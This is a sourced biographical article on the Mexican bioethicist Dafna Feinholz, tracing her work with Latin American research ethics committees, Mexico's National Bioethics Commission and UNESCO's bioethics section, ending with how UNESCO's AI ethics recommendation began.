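# Dafna Feinholz: from Mexico's National Bioethics Commission to AI ethics at UNESCO

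## Training, first posts and research ethics committees in Latin America

Dafna Feinholz, who also signs as Dafna Feinholz Klip, is a Mexican psychologist and bioethicist. Since September 2009 she has headed UNESCO's bioethics and ethics of science section, where she has worked on its standards for artificial intelligence and neurotechnology. She previously worked in Mexican public health. According to the Council of Europe's one-page biography, *Dafna Feinholz*, she headed the reproductive epidemiology department at the National Institute of Perinatology and was research and planning director of the health ministry's Women and Health programme. She then became academic coordinator of the National Commission of the Human Genome and later executive director of the National Bioethics Commission, her last post before UNESCO. From 2000 to 2006 she also chaired the Latin American Forum of Ethics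 Committees in Health Research (FLACEIS).

Bioethics is the study of the ethical questions that medicine, the life sciences and their technologies raise. Hospitals and research institutes handle many of these questions through committees, and two kinds matter for Feinholz's career.

A research ethics committee reviews studies on people before they start and can refuse them. *Ética de la Investigación Científica* (2025), a Spanish-language guide for researchers, defines it as an independent body with members from several disciplines. If a company wants to test a new asthma drug on children at a public hospital, for example, the committee asks whether the likely benefit justifies the risk and checks that parents will understand the consent form.

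A hospital bioethics committee advises on patient care and does not review research. For example, a family may want doctors to keep an unconscious man on a ventilator when the doctors believe it only prolongs his dying. The committee hears both sides and gives an opinion, but the people responsible for his care make the decision.

### Training and first posts

The contributor notes in *Indigenous Peoples, Consent and Benefit Sharing* (Wynberg, Schroeder and Chennells, 2009) give the fullest account of Feinholz's education. They list a bachelor's and a master's degree in psychology and a doctorate in research psychology, all from the Universidad Iberoamericana in Mexico. She also took a master's in bioethics at the Universidad Complutense in Madrid and studied at the Kennedy Institute of Ethics and the Harvard School of Public Health in the United States.

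Most summaries of her career repeat a single official biography. *Dafna Feinholz Klip*, published by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, follows the Council of Europe's version nearly word for word, so it is not independent evidence. For the years before the National Bioethics Commission, a 2001 press report independently confirms that she led FLACEIS and taught the World Health Organization's guidelines for ethics committees. Her degrees and first posts are documented in biographical notes of the kind that speakers and authors usually supply themselves. Nothing contradicts these notes, but their repetition in several places does not add evidence.

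The biographies also give no dates for the early posts, but the history of the institutions narrows the possibilities. President Ernesto Zedillo and two ministers created the National Commission of the Human Genome on 23 October 2000, according to the Revista de la Universidad de México (2010), so Feinholz cannot have coordinated its academic work before then. Julio Frenk, then health minister, said in a speech of March 2003, printed as *Perspectivas del Programa Mujer y Salud* (2004), that the ministry had presented the Women and Health programme two years earlier. If the biographies list her posts in order, and if she joined the programme only after its launch, she held both posts after March 2001, in the same years as her work for FLACEIS.

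Frenk's speech gives some idea of the work a research and planning director there would have had. The programme was to extend women's health beyond reproduction to depression, addiction, heart disease and violence, and to make the ministry break down its statistics by sex. One of its first projects, carried out with the National Institute of Public Health, was a national survey of women who used public clinics and hospitals about violence. Eight per cent said they were living with a violent partner, 21 per cent had suffered some kind of violence in the previous twelve months, and 35 per cent had suffered it at some point in their lives. Frenk does not mention Feinholz, and her part in the survey is unknown.

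Biographies of Feinholz disagree about her rank in the programme. TRUST's *Dafna Feinholz*, from a European project on research ethics, lists her as director of the whole programme, while the Council of Europe and ITU biographies list her as its director of research and planning. In an editorial on a Women and Health forum, written with Vadillo-Ortega, Blanca Rico Galindo signed as the programme's coordinator. Feinholz and Rico Galindo could have led the programme at different times, but the narrower title fits the evidence better.

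### FLACEIS and the 2001 course in Uruguay

*Ante todo seres humanos* (2001), an article by the journalist Sergio Israel in the magazine of Uruguay's medical union, the Sindicato Médico del Uruguay (SMU), supports this part of the official biography. It dates the founding of FLACEIS to a meeting in Mexico City in October 2000 and names Feinholz as the forum's president. The biography calls her "the founder", while Israel writes that representatives of several countries founded the forum together. Both can be true if she was the organiser among them, but Israel does not describe her that way.

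The forum's first activity was a course on research ethics committees, held from 16 to 18 August 2001 at the union's holiday centre in Solís. Participants came from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and the United States. Rules varied widely across the region. Uruguay had followed the Mercosur trade bloc in putting bioethical norms into a decree, but nobody was applying it yet. Argentina had regulations but no law. Chile did good research but had no such rules. Brazil had made real progress with its committees, while Paraguay was only starting as international trials began recruiting there. Betzana Zambrano, a paediatrician who spoke to the magazine about the forum's principles, said that some doctors ran studies without telling an ethics committee, often because they did not know they should.

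One aim of the course was to spread the World Health Organization's *Operational Guidelines for Ethics Committees That Review Biomedical Research*, published the year before. According to Wynberg and colleagues, Feinholz belonged to the international team that wrote the guidelines and was responsible for the Spanish translation. The Uruguayan report confirms only that she presented them in Solís. Other sessions went step by step through what researchers must submit, how they obtain consent, and how a committee evaluates a study, reaches a decision and communicates it.

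The union's president, Barrett Díaz Pose, said doctors needed such a manual even though they already had the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles for research on people. Díaz Pose argued that justice and equity are ideals medicine approaches slowly, but a doctor who receives an offer to join a trial has to answer now and needs requirements, procedures and some form of follow-up to do so.

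Feinholz made the same point more sharply, saying that it was one thing for a rule to be written down and another for it to happen in reality. She thought declarations were useful but that putting something into practice had more effect. For example, she said, no ethics committee should accept a protocol (the written plan of a study) that falls short of the standards. A committee can enforce those standards because a researcher who needs its approval cannot start without it, whereas a researcher can sign a declaration and then ignore it without consequence. If every committee in a region applies the same standard, a sponsor also gains nothing by taking a rejected study to another hospital there.

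That works only if the committees exist, if researchers have to go to them, and if the members are free to refuse. The first two conditions were missing in much of the region, as participants heard at the course. On the third, Feinholz said the research community should have two virtues, the independence of committees to act and honesty in exposing weaknesses. Independence is hard to secure because a committee often sits inside the institution whose staff want the study and whose budget may depend on it. In Solís, Feinholz shared a panel on building the forum's national and regional networks with Zambrano, who worked for the vaccine maker Aventis Pasteur. The magazine records no objection to this, and Zambrano argued that the care of participants must come before other interests. SMU quotes Feinholz on the value of independence but includes no proposal from her for protecting it.

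TRUST adds that the WHO supported FLACEIS. How many committees the forum trained or changed under her chairmanship, the biographies do not say.

### The Maya bioprospecting dispute in Chiapas

Feinholz's emphasis on what happens in practice rather than on paper assumes that it is clear whose consent a study needs. In a hospital trial, it is the patient's or the parent's. A few years later, she wrote about a case in which this was disputed. *The Limitations of Good Intent* (Feinholz-Klip, García Barrios and Cook Lucas, 2009) examined the collapse of the Maya International Cooperative Biodiversity Group (Maya ICBG), a project in the highlands of Chiapas in southern Mexico.

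The project was set up to search for plants and other organisms whose compounds might become commercial products, a practice known as bioprospecting. It began in 1998 with a five-year, $2.5 million grant from a group of US agencies. Brent Berlin, an anthropologist at the University of Georgia, led it in partnership with ECOSUR, a Mexican research centre, and Molecular Nature Limited, a small Welsh company. The researchers planned to use Maya healers' knowledge of medicinal plants to identify promising species. They also planned local medicinal gardens, a survey of the region's flora in the Maya languages, and a fund, PROMAYA, to hold the Maya share of any income.

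The team took consent seriously by the standards of the time. According to the chapter in Wynberg and colleagues, it invited local authorities and villagers to ECOSUR for an eight-hour visit that included a tour of the laboratories and a play in the local languages about the project's aims. If a hamlet showed interest, the team performed the play again for its assembly and asked for a signed agreement. The form followed guidelines from the US health department, the National Institutes of Health and the University of Georgia's own research ethics committee. Within three months, 46 of 47 hamlets had agreed.

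An organisation of traditional healers and midwives was the first to object, after its members saw a contract in June 1999 that the three research partners had already signed. COMPITCH, a council of about 1,100 healers from eleven organisations, took up the case with the help of RAFI, an international campaign group that opposed bioprospecting. The critics said the team had told villagers too little about patents, a subject the researchers had deliberately left for a later round of consent. They also objected that, by their calculation, the Maya would receive 0.25 per cent of drug profits, and the whole indigenous population would get the same share as a single research partner.

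In September 2000 Mexico's environment ministry refused the permit for biological testing, saying that the agreements came from hamlets and the law required agreement at the municipal level. ECOSUR declared a moratorium and then, in October 2001, suspended its part in the project. The funders ended the grant before any bioprospecting had begun.

Feinholz-Klip and colleagues concluded that all the parties shared the blame. The main cause, in their view, was the lack of a consent process built on trust and adequate representation. Their strongest evidence is that the researchers had settled the terms for sharing benefits and appointed the first outside experts to PROMAYA's board before approaching the communities. Villagers could accept or decline the arrangement but had no part in making it, and signing even a good consent form could not make up for that.

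The chapter compares the Chiapas case with that of the San peoples of southern Africa. A South African research council had patented an appetite suppressant from *Hoodia*, a plant the San had long used, without consulting them. This was a far worse start than the one in Chiapas, yet the San later won a share of the income. They had formed a common organisation in 1996 and declared their heritage a collective asset two years later, so there was somebody to negotiate with. The researchers in Chiapas treated the lack of such a body as an obstacle, but the chapter argues that an earlier and more open dialogue might have helped one to form.

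Others who studied the failure disagree about what would have counted as valid consent. In *Community Autonomy and the Maya ICBG Project in Chiapas, Mexico*, Berlin and Berlin defend each community's right to make its own agreements and fault the campaign groups for denying it. Their point is serious, since the protest overrode 46 hamlets that had agreed. But the study area held as many as 8,000 hamlets, and COMPITCH maintained that the plants and the knowledge belonged to all the Maya, including those outside Mexico. On that view, no number of separate community agreements would have been enough. Nigh (2002), an anthropologist, went further, arguing that such projects violate indigenous ideas of nature, medicine and property, an objection that a better consent procedure would hardly meet.

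Feinholz and her co-authors stand between these positions. They accept that a project of this kind could be legitimate, but they reject the Berlins' later suggestion that knowledge shared across many communities is in the public domain, because it would undercut the agreement the San had won. They do not address the hardest part of the problem, which is how a representative body should treat a hamlet that wants to sign when the majority refuses. One of the three, Luis García Barrios of ECOSUR, had helped to run the project's community development work. They nevertheless criticise ECOSUR and the Georgia team for too much optimism about building trust, though they credit some ECOSUR researchers with seeing the problem. Feinholz signed as a member of the National Bioethics Commission. The text does not divide the work among its authors, so the conclusions are joint.

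## Executive director of Mexico's National Bioethics Commission

Feinholz signed the Chiapas chapter as a member of Mexico's National Bioethics Commission (CONBIOETICA). The commission began as a small discussion group that the physician Manuel Velasco Suárez started in 1989 within the General Health Council, a federal health authority. On 30 March 1992, the council made it an advisory commission at the proposal of the health minister, Jesús Kumate. Martha Tarasco Michel, who attended the early meetings, writes in the commission's anniversary book, *Perspectivas CONBIOÉTICA en su 30 Aniversario 1992-2022* (2024), that they took place on Fridays from noon to four in a former cloister in central Mexico City and covered subjects from head transplants to the treatment of laboratory animals.

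President Ernesto Zedillo made the commission permanent on 23 October 2000, the same day he created the genome commission where Feinholz later worked. It was still not independent, because the health minister chaired it and the person who ran it was only the minister's technical secretary. Tarasco Michel writes that it also relied on the ministry and other government bodies for its organisation and budget, and that they sometimes interfered with its work.

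### The decree of 7 September 2005

President Vicente Fox's decree of 7 September 2005 made the commission a "deconcentrated body" of the health ministry, an agency with its own field of work within a ministry. It gained technical and operational autonomy, but Márquez Mendoza, Veytia López and Guadarrama Guadarrama (2013) point out in *Panorama histórico de la Bioética en México* that it remained subordinate to the federal health ministry.

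Under the order of 2000, the commission was to promote the study and observance of ethical values in medical care and health research. The decree gave it a much broader mandate to create a "bioethical culture" in Mexico, encourage debate across disciplines and sectors, and develop ethical norms for health care, research and teaching. Its functions included setting health policies related to bioethics, giving institutions and social groups the information they needed on disputed questions, and promoting state bioethics commissions, hospital bioethics committees and research ethics committees.

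Much of this depended on persuasion. For example, the commission could encourage a hospital to set up a bioethics committee but could not yet force one to. It was also tied to the federal government, which funded its operating budget and whose health minister chose its president. Ruiz de Chávez, Orozco and Olaiz (2017), who all worked for the commission, write in *The Past, Present, and Future of Mexico's National Bioethics Commission* that the minister also appointed the members of its council directly.

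Julio Frenk, the health minister at the time of the decree, had a political reason for wanting the change. Guillermo Soberón, a former health minister whom Frenk asked to lead the commission, writes in a memoir quoted in the anniversary book that right-wing groups inside the government were pressing Frenk to let them take it over. According to Soberón, Frenk feared they would use the commission to oppose measures such as the morning-after pill, but thought they would respect it if Soberón were in charge. Soberón answered that his presence guaranteed nothing. Frenk later said that a separate body could settle questions that might be politically awkward for a minister.

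The decree therefore protected the commission from Frenk's opponents better than from the minister himself. A later minister with different views could have appointed a president who shared them, but Soberón kept his post when José Ángel Córdova Villalobos replaced Frenk. The first council deliberately included people with differing views. Among them were Roberto Blancarte, a sociologist who wrote on secularism and bioethics, and José Kuthy, a physician who had run the medical school of the Universidad Anáhuac, a Catholic university.

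### Feinholz's appointment and duties

Soberón became president of the new council on 20 September 2005, thirteen days after the decree. He had led the commission since August 2004, according to the historical chapter in *Guía nacional para la integración y el funcionamiento de los Comités Hospitalarios* (Verástegui Avilés, Torres Mejía and Feinholz Klip, 2012). This is why some accounts start his tenure a year earlier than others.

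Soberón invited Feinholz to be executive director. José Cuauhtémoc Valdés Olmedo, who worked with Soberón for almost fifty years and wrote the anniversary book's chapter on him, attributes the choice to her training and her experience of bioethics at the National Institute of Perinatology. She had probably worked under Soberón before, since he had been executive secretary of the genome commission and her biographies list her as its academic coordinator. The government closed the genome commission on 2 August 2004 and transferred its resources to the bioethics commission.

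Neither her biographies nor the anniversary book gives the date of her appointment. The decree provided for an executive director alongside the council, so she cannot have held the post in that form before September 2005, though she may have joined the staff earlier. In 2005 she and Soberón published joint comments on UNESCO's planned declaration on bioethics. She left for UNESCO in September 2009, the month Soberón's term ended.

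Soberón presided over a council of three women and three men, and never needed to use his casting vote. The council debated issues and assessed whether the commission was meeting its responsibilities. As executive director, Feinholz presumably ran the staff and the programmes, but there is little in published accounts about her daily work. Soberón is usually credited, either alone or together with her.

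Her official biography credits her with giving the commission a more independent legal status and a mission of informing society and decision-makers instead of issuing verdicts. It also credits her with introducing the first national guidelines for both kinds of committee, training committee members, and promoting the law that separated the two kinds.

Frenk and Soberón were most responsible for the commission's new legal status. Frenk recalled that Soberón began by drafting a plan for a deconcentrated body with strong legal standing. Feinholz may have helped with the draft if she was on the staff by then, but the decree that created her post came before her appointment. It is safer to credit her with helping to make the new arrangement work.

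### Informing the public and stopping a study

The decree tasked the commission with informing people about disputed questions, and Soberón and Feinholz edited three books that did so. *Homofobia y salud* (2007) grew out of a 2005 congress on prejudice against homosexual people and its effects on health. *Muerte digna* (2008) was about dying with dignity. *Aspectos sociales de la bioética* collected papers from a seminar held with El Colegio de México, a research institute, in October 2007. Its contributors discussed secularism, the right to health and how a gender perspective should affect the ethical review of research.

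However, the commission also made at least one decision that looks very much like a verdict. Soberón writes that his commission had to suspend a study in which researchers had implanted pig pancreatic cells in children with type 1 diabetes. The study had already been stopped once, while Fernando Cano Valle led the commission, from 2002 to 2003. The researchers had not followed the protocol or taken every precaution, and their consent forms were defective. Soberón adds that the suspension annoyed the sponsors, but that such bodies exist for that purpose.

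The suspension is consistent with the strict position on protocols that Feinholz had taken in Uruguay in 2001, but it is harder to reconcile with her biography's description of the commission. Soberón does not mention what part she played in the decision.

Most of the commission's work was still advisory, as the biography says. The Comisión Nacional de Bioética's *30 años CONBIOÉTICA* counts 100 technical opinions and 34 public statements over the commission's first thirty years, on subjects including abortion, conscientious objection and transplants between species. But the commission could also take a firm position and, in the pig-cell case, stop a study.

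### The national guides and the training of members

The guides are the achievement most clearly attributable to Feinholz personally. The hospital guide credits its first edition to her, Emma Verástegui Avilés and José Torres Mejía. Its companion for research committees, *Guía nacional para la integración y el funcionamiento de los Comités* (Verástegui Avilés, Torres Mejía and Feinholz Klip, 2013), credits the same three people. Valdés Olmedo dates both first editions to Soberón's tenure.

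According to Tarasco Michel, a 1987 regulation had already required Mexican hospitals to set up research ethics committees. The guides added common criteria for who should sit on a committee and how it should work. The 2013 edition of the research guide covers how to evaluate a protocol, communicate the decision and monitor the study afterwards. The course in Solís had covered much of the same material.

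The 2012 edition of the hospital guide explains the need for bioethics committees with a case from Seattle in the 1960s. A new device had made long-term dialysis possible, but the city's kidney centre had room for fewer than ten patients, and an estimated 20,000 Americans a year needed the treatment. The centre asked a minister of religion, a lawyer, a builder, a businessman, a labour leader and two doctors who were not kidney specialists to choose among the candidates. They first judged each case on its circumstances and gradually developed criteria, which academics and the press criticised. Like the Seattle committee, a Mexican hospital committee brings people from outside a specialty into decisions that medical knowledge alone cannot settle, but it only makes recommendations.

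The later editions also address committee independence, which Feinholz had called for in Solís. Under the 2013 research guide, committees should work free of political, institutional, professional and commercial influence, and should write down their criteria for appointing and removing members. This makes it harder for a hospital director to drop a troublesome member without explanation. Other people updated the guides after Feinholz left, so she may not have written these passages.

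There is less evidence of training. The commission held a colloquium in 2006 on how to form both kinds of committee. That August, the philosopher Norman Daniels led a workshop on setting priorities among high-cost research. The commission also opened a centre to collect and distribute information on bioethics. Soberón says he wanted health institutions to have professionally trained people who could handle bioethical decisions. None of these accounts records how many committee members took part or whether their committees worked better afterwards.

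### The 2007 article and the 2011 law

Isabel Luengas, Feinholz and Soberón described the commission's purpose and work in a 64-page article, *Comisión Nacional de Bioética: su entender, su quehacer*, in the second issue of its journal, *Debate bioético*, in 2007. As quoted by Márquez Mendoza and colleagues, they distinguished hospital committees from research committees in the usual way, but extended the hospital committees' work to public health and teaching and expected research committees to follow projects after approving them. The article appeared four years before the reform that wrote both kinds of committee into the General Health Law.

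That reform appeared in the official gazette on 14 December 2011, more than two years after she had left. It added article 41 Bis to the law and changed article 98. According to Verástegui Avilés and colleagues, it required a bioethics committee in every public or private hospital with more than 30 beds, and a research ethics committee in every institution that did research on people, including universities. This went further than the plan Soberón describes in his memoir, which called for hospital committees in specialist hospitals and in general hospitals that did research.

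The federal executive proposed the reform and Congress passed it. Manuel Ruiz de Chávez, Soberón's successor, led the commission at the time, and Tarasco Michel credits him with the legal advances of those years. But Feinholz helped prepare the reform. In a 2010 tribute to Soberón, she wrote that the commission was helping to design bills to standardise the names and functions of the different committees. The tribute is not a neutral source, since it was friendly to Soberón and described work she had shared, but it predates the reform, so it is good evidence that the idea was not added to her record afterwards. She can be credited with defining the two kinds of committee and promoting a law to separate them, but not with getting it passed.

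Work from the Soberón years also helped in applying the reform. The health minister cited the 2005 decree as part of his legal authority in the Secretaría de Salud's *Acuerdo por el que se emiten las Disposiciones Generales para la Integracion*, which set binding rules for hospital committees in October 2012.

The reform made real but incomplete progress by the test Feinholz had set in Uruguay, which was whether a rule is followed in practice. Ruiz de Chávez and colleagues report that 712 hospitals had a bioethics committee in 2016, while only 80 institutional research ethics committees were registered nationwide. Others may have been working without registration, but the commission would have had difficulty supervising them.

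### State commissions and the limits of the commission's reach

On 27 February 2003, the National Health Council, which brings together the federal and state health ministers, agreed in Monterrey that every state should create its own bioethics commission. The national commission, which needed partners outside Mexico City, had proposed this before Soberón and Feinholz took over, and they helped carry it out. The state commissions held their first national meeting in 2005 and a third regional meeting in 2008, and Valdés Olmedo says that more of them formed or grew stronger in these years.

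The national commission did not control the state commissions, which answer to the state health ministries and, as Ruiz de Chávez and colleagues put it, adapt to the political profile of each state's executive. A state government with little interest in bioethics could therefore leave its commission weak. The three officials defend the arrangement, arguing that public decisions should reflect each region's ethical views and cultural diversity. They add that the state commissions help set up and train committees, while the national commission still handles registration.

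Another criticism, made by Juan Garza Ramos in the anniversary book, was that the commission had concentrated on treating illness and neglected prevention, the social causes of disease and the environment. Garza Ramos, who ran the commission in 2003 and 2004, tried to bring in vets, biologists, lawyers and other ministries, but found that government institutions were built more to compete than to cooperate. Under Soberón, the commission again focused mainly on health care. He defends this in his memoir, saying that the commission pressed other parts of government to take responsibility for matters such as environmental protection. But in 2017 his successor Ruiz de Chávez and colleagues still wanted its remit to cover research on animals and the effects of climate change on health.

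## Head of UNESCO's bioethics section from 2009

Before she worked there, Feinholz represented Mexico at the meetings where UNESCO's Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee (IGBC), a body of 36 government representatives, discussed the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, according to the Council of Europe. This was probably before she became executive director of the Mexican commission.

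### The 2005 declaration and Article 14

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, started its bioethics programme in 1993 and produced declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on human genetic data in 2003. Its member states then wanted broader principles that countries could base their own laws on despite cultural, political and religious differences.

Feinholz described the drafting in an interview that her old commission, CONBIOÉTICA (2014), published in its gazette. The International Bioethics Committee (IBC), a group of independent experts, worked on the text with the IGBC. The drafters presented early versions at regional workshops, sent out questionnaires and revised the text based on the answers. They consulted civil society and religious groups as well as specialists. The gazette describes Mexico's part in this as very active but does not report what Feinholz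 argued for.

Feinholz recalled that a dispute over Article 14, on social responsibility and health, came close to dividing the negotiators and stopping the declaration altogether. In the article, states affirm that promoting health is a central purpose of government and that scientific progress should improve access to health care, essential medicines, food and water, and help to reduce poverty. She said many countries, which she did not name, did not consider this a bioethical subject and wanted to leave it out.

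They disagreed about how far bioethics extends. Suppose a company tests a tuberculosis drug in a poor country on participants who understand the risks and consent freely. If bioethics covers only the treatment of patients and research participants, the company may have met its obligations. If it also covers social responsibility, somebody has to ask whether people in that country will be able to get the drug. Governments may have had a practical reason to resist the broader view, since a rule on consent mostly constrains doctors and researchers, while citizens can cite a principle on access to medicines against their own health ministry.

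Article 14 stayed in the declaration, which the General Conference, the assembly of all UNESCO's member states, adopted by acclamation on 19 October 2005. The UN News Centre's report, *UNESCO adopts Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (2005), featured social responsibility prominently. In *La salud colectiva en el contexto de la bioética global*, Garrafa, Irrazábal and Manchola Castillo (2023) write that the foundations of bioethics changed substantially in 2005. Volnei Garrafa later sat on the IBC, so this is partly an insider's view. Feinholz, too, regarded the article as an advance.

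### What a section chief decides

In September 2009 Feinholz became chief of the bioethics and ethics of science section in UNESCO's social and human sciences sector. She arrived at an awkward time, during UNESCO's debate over a convention against human reproductive cloning. *The global governance of human cloning* recounts that UNESCO had announced a "normative pause" after three declarations in a decade, but began to consider the convention in 2008. Its working group recommended a convention that year, decided in 2009 that more dialogue would be enough, and returned to the idea in 2010. The member states could not agree, and UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011.

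No section chief could have settled that question. Feinholz belongs to the Secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, who prepare and carry out the member states' decisions. As she told the gazette, UNESCO is the countries that make it up. The General Conference adopts standards and approves the budget, and the Executive Board, a smaller group of states, ranks the programmes.

The staff influence standards through the work of preparing them. UNESCO (2017), an evaluation by an outside consultant, describes headquarters staff as responsible for the aims and content of training, for monitoring how states apply the standards, and for organising consultations on new ones. The section's chief can therefore affect who gives an opinion on a draft and how the drafters use it, but she cannot stop governments from deleting an article they dislike.

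Feinholz also had few staff and little money. After a financial crisis in 2011, UNESCO cut its budget by about 35 per cent in 2012. Spending on bioethics and science ethics activities, excluding salaries, fell from $2.2 million in 2010–2011 to $400,000 in 2012–2013, and only partly recovered. By June 2017 the section had six staff at headquarters, including Feinholz. Twelve colleagues in field offices covered the programme, but only the one in Montevideo worked on bioethics full time. According to a later version of her official biography, Feinholz also became acting director of the division above her section.

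### The three advisory bodies

Much of the section's work is running the secretariats of three advisory bodies. The IBC's 36 experts, appointed as individuals by UNESCO's Director-General, write reports on the life sciences. The IGBC's 36 member states, elected by the General Conference, give governments' views on the IBC's work. COMEST, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, has 18 appointed members and covers science and technology more widely, including climate change.

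Feinholz told Gènéthique, a French bioethics news site, in September 2014 that the IBC draws up its own programme of work. For example, its experts discussed sharing the benefits of research at the end of a session in Seoul in June 2013 and then added the subject to their programme. They debated it in Paris in September 2014, when they also met the IGBC, and issued a report in 2015. The Secretariat organised the meetings, but it was the committee that argued, according to Donders and Tararas in *Mainstreaming Science and Human Rights in UNESCO*, that people should take part in producing knowledge instead of merely receiving its benefits from above.

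Reports like this one also allow the IBC to interpret the 2005 declaration without reopening it. Feeney (2024), in *Catching the next wave*, asks whether the declaration is due for revision after twenty years and points out that the World Medical Association had amended or clarified its Declaration of Helsinki nine times. He acknowledges that the comparison may be unfair. The dispute over Article 14 is a reason for caution, because states that reopen the text to add provisions could also remove existing ones.

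The three bodies had two secretariats until 2014, when UNESCO merged the secretariats and saved about 28 per cent of the staff time. The IBC and COMEST began to meet together, and COMEST, which had struggled to produce reports, became more active. But the evaluators found the remaining staff overstretched. Some interviewees also thought IBC members were not selected transparently enough. The rules require the Director-General to balance cultures and regions, but UNESCO does not publish how the final choice is made.

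### A common floor and local priorities

In the 2014 interview, Feinholz said that UNESCO looks for a "common ethical floor" within the world's diversity, a minimum that countries can share without agreeing on everything. The principles in the declaration, such as justice, apply everywhere, but she thought each country should decide which problems to deal with first.

She used the example of Mexico, which has many ethnic groups and where some people lack basic health care while others face the dilemmas of advanced medicine. An office in Paris would find it very hard to rank those problems, so she wanted countries to have their own means of doing it. She said UNESCO worked towards this through committees, education and public debate.

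The committees she meant were national bodies like the one she had run in Mexico. She wanted them to include several disciplines, a balance of men and women, and the different groups in a society, so that a government would hear from everyone a decision might affect. UNESCO's programme for new committees predates her arrival. Its staff first assess what a country has and help it set up a committee. They then organise three years of training, starting with working methods, then covering bioethics and subjects of local interest. In 2015, governments set up 19 new committees, 11 of them in Africa.

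The evaluators found that three years of training was too long, because many committee members left before it ended. The committees' place in government also caused friction. UNESCO prefers a ministry with a broad mandate, such as education, while the World Health Organization prefers the health ministry, where Mexico has its commission.

UNESCO offers a 30-hour core curriculum for universities. The first volume has a teaching unit on each principle of the 2005 declaration, and the second contains exercises, readings, videos and cases. Feinholz said that 30 or 40 universities worldwide had piloted the curriculum, with structured feedback from students and teachers. The curriculum is mainly for future health workers, but law faculties can use it too. UNESCO also trains judges with two companion books, one on human dignity and one on benefit and harm, which use court cases from various countries.

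She insisted that the course was practical. A teacher covering consent, for example, should go beyond the theory and have students work out what a hospital or a ministry ought to do. She said that many research ethics committees take too narrow a view of their job. Besides checking that participants have consented, a committee should ask what will happen after the study. She was also concerned that in much international research local scientists have little chance to choose the subject, design the methods or interpret the results.

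The curriculum seems to have been the most successful of these tools. UNESCO estimated that 31 universities introduced it between 2010 and 2016. Respondents to the evaluators' surveys rated it the most effective part of the ethics education programme, partly because it needs little support from headquarters. About 560 people from 60 countries also completed a course for ethics teachers, but there is less evidence of what they did afterwards because nobody systematically followed up with them.

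Feinholz's third line of work was public debate. She saw bioethics as everybody's business because it concerns how people want to live and die and how a society uses its resources. UNESCO produced materials for journalists and guides to help national committees lead discussions. She admitted that UNESCO's work still reached policymakers, scholars and leading researchers more than the general population.

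The programmes only partly reflected her principle of local priorities. The evaluators heard that experts, rather than the countries receiving help, often chose the subjects for training, and that national committees had no good way to influence the advisory bodies' agendas. The management replied that governments could already speak through the IGBC, promised wider consultation and said it was revising the training. The IGBC is a weak answer to the complaint about national committees, because its members speak for governments and the committees are supposed to be independent of governments. Latin America did better than other regions, which the evaluators credited to the full-time specialist in Montevideo.

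### Climate change and the status of scientists

In 2017, UNESCO's member states adopted two texts that took the section's work well beyond medicine. According to her official biography, Feinholz had a leading role in both. The texts came under the ethics of science programme, which the Executive Board had ranked below bioethics in 2013 and which received only about a quarter of the two programmes' combined budget.

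The first was the Declaration of Ethical Principles in relation to Climate Change. COMEST had worked towards such a text for years, and in late 2015 the General Conference asked the Director-General to prepare one. Feinholz's section then drew up a timetable, collected nominations for an expert group, organised its meeting, managed the drafting and consulted the member states in writing. Government representatives agreed on a text in 2017 and sent it to the General Conference.

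Some of its principles closely resemble those of medical ethics. People should try to foresee and avoid harm, both from climate change and from the measures taken against it. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states should not delay cost-effective action because full scientific certainty is lacking. They should also seek other countries' cooperation before deploying a technology that could harm those countries. For example, a government that wanted to cool its territory by spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere would first have to approach its neighbours. For Donders and Tararas, the main novelty is the commitment to base decisions on the best available science while taking local and indigenous knowledge into account.

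The second text, the Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers, replaced a 1974 recommendation that had not been part of the bioethics programme. The General Conference ordered the revision in 2013. Feinholz's section led the work with UNESCO's natural sciences sector. It consulted states and scientific organisations, hired consultants to help write the new version, and raised money for an intergovernmental meeting.

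The 1974 text dealt with the position of researchers and the peaceful use of their work. Its replacement covers the whole process of science and ties it to human rights, including everyone's right to share in scientific progress. Under it, states should protect researchers' freedom, encourage them to share data and methods, and remove obstacles that keep women and other underrepresented groups out of science. They should also treat public spending on research as a long-term investment in the public interest. The new text goes far beyond the review of studies on people, but it includes the duties of researchers and the sharing of benefits, two of Feinholz's concerns from that field.

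UNESCO's account supports the claim that her section led both processes, but does not mention her individually in describing them. Outside experts did much of the drafting. Her "leading role" most plausibly means that she directed the work between the states' request for a text and their vote on it. UNESCO later used a similar procedure for its standard on artificial intelligence.

### Standards that states can ignore

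A serious criticism of all these texts is that nobody can enforce them, so a country that does nothing to follow them risks little more than embarrassment. As Donders and Tararas point out, UNESCO's science standards are declarations and recommendations, not treaties, and states largely control the monitoring. Under the recommendation on researchers, for example, governments report on their own conduct every four years, and the Executive Board, made up of other governments, examines the reports.

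Donders and Tararas reply that the texts show broad agreement among states and can influence binding law. In April 2020 the UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights published its interpretation of the treaty's right to benefit from science. It named the 2005 bioethics declaration and the 2017 recommendation on researchers among its sources, so voluntary texts helped define what a treaty requires. The reply is a good one, but this influence is indirect, since a patient or researcher still depends on a government to act on the committee's interpretation.

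Feinholz had made a version of this criticism herself in Uruguay in 2001, and in 2014 she said the great challenge after UNESCO's texts are adopted is to make them known and apply them. She relied mainly on national committees to do this, but they too depend on governments, which create them and may stop funding them. The evaluators struggled to establish even how many committees existed at the end of 2016.

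## How AI and neurotechnology entered her remit

AI entered the work of Feinholz's section through COMEST, one of the three advisory bodies it served. In 2019 the commission produced a preliminary study of AI ethics. According to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the study covered AI's implications for UNESCO's own fields of education, science, culture, and communication and information. In November 2019 the General Conference told the Director-General to prepare a standard in the form of a recommendation and submit it in 2021.

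In May 2024, the Revista de la Universidad de México published Feinholz's *La UNESCO y el marco ético mundial para la IA*, an essay for general readers giving her account of why governments wanted a global ethical framework for AI. The OECD, the European Commission, universities, governments and companies were all writing codes for AI, some to promote growth or innovation and others to protect rights. She called the result a patchwork. The regional bodies behind some of the codes had few members, while UNESCO had 193.

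An Ad Hoc Expert Group of outside specialists wrote the first draft in 2020. The group's drafts and the published Recommendation carry the document code SHS/BIO, which stands for the social and human sciences sector and bioethics. Government representatives agreed on a text in June 2021, and the General Conference adopted it on 23 November.

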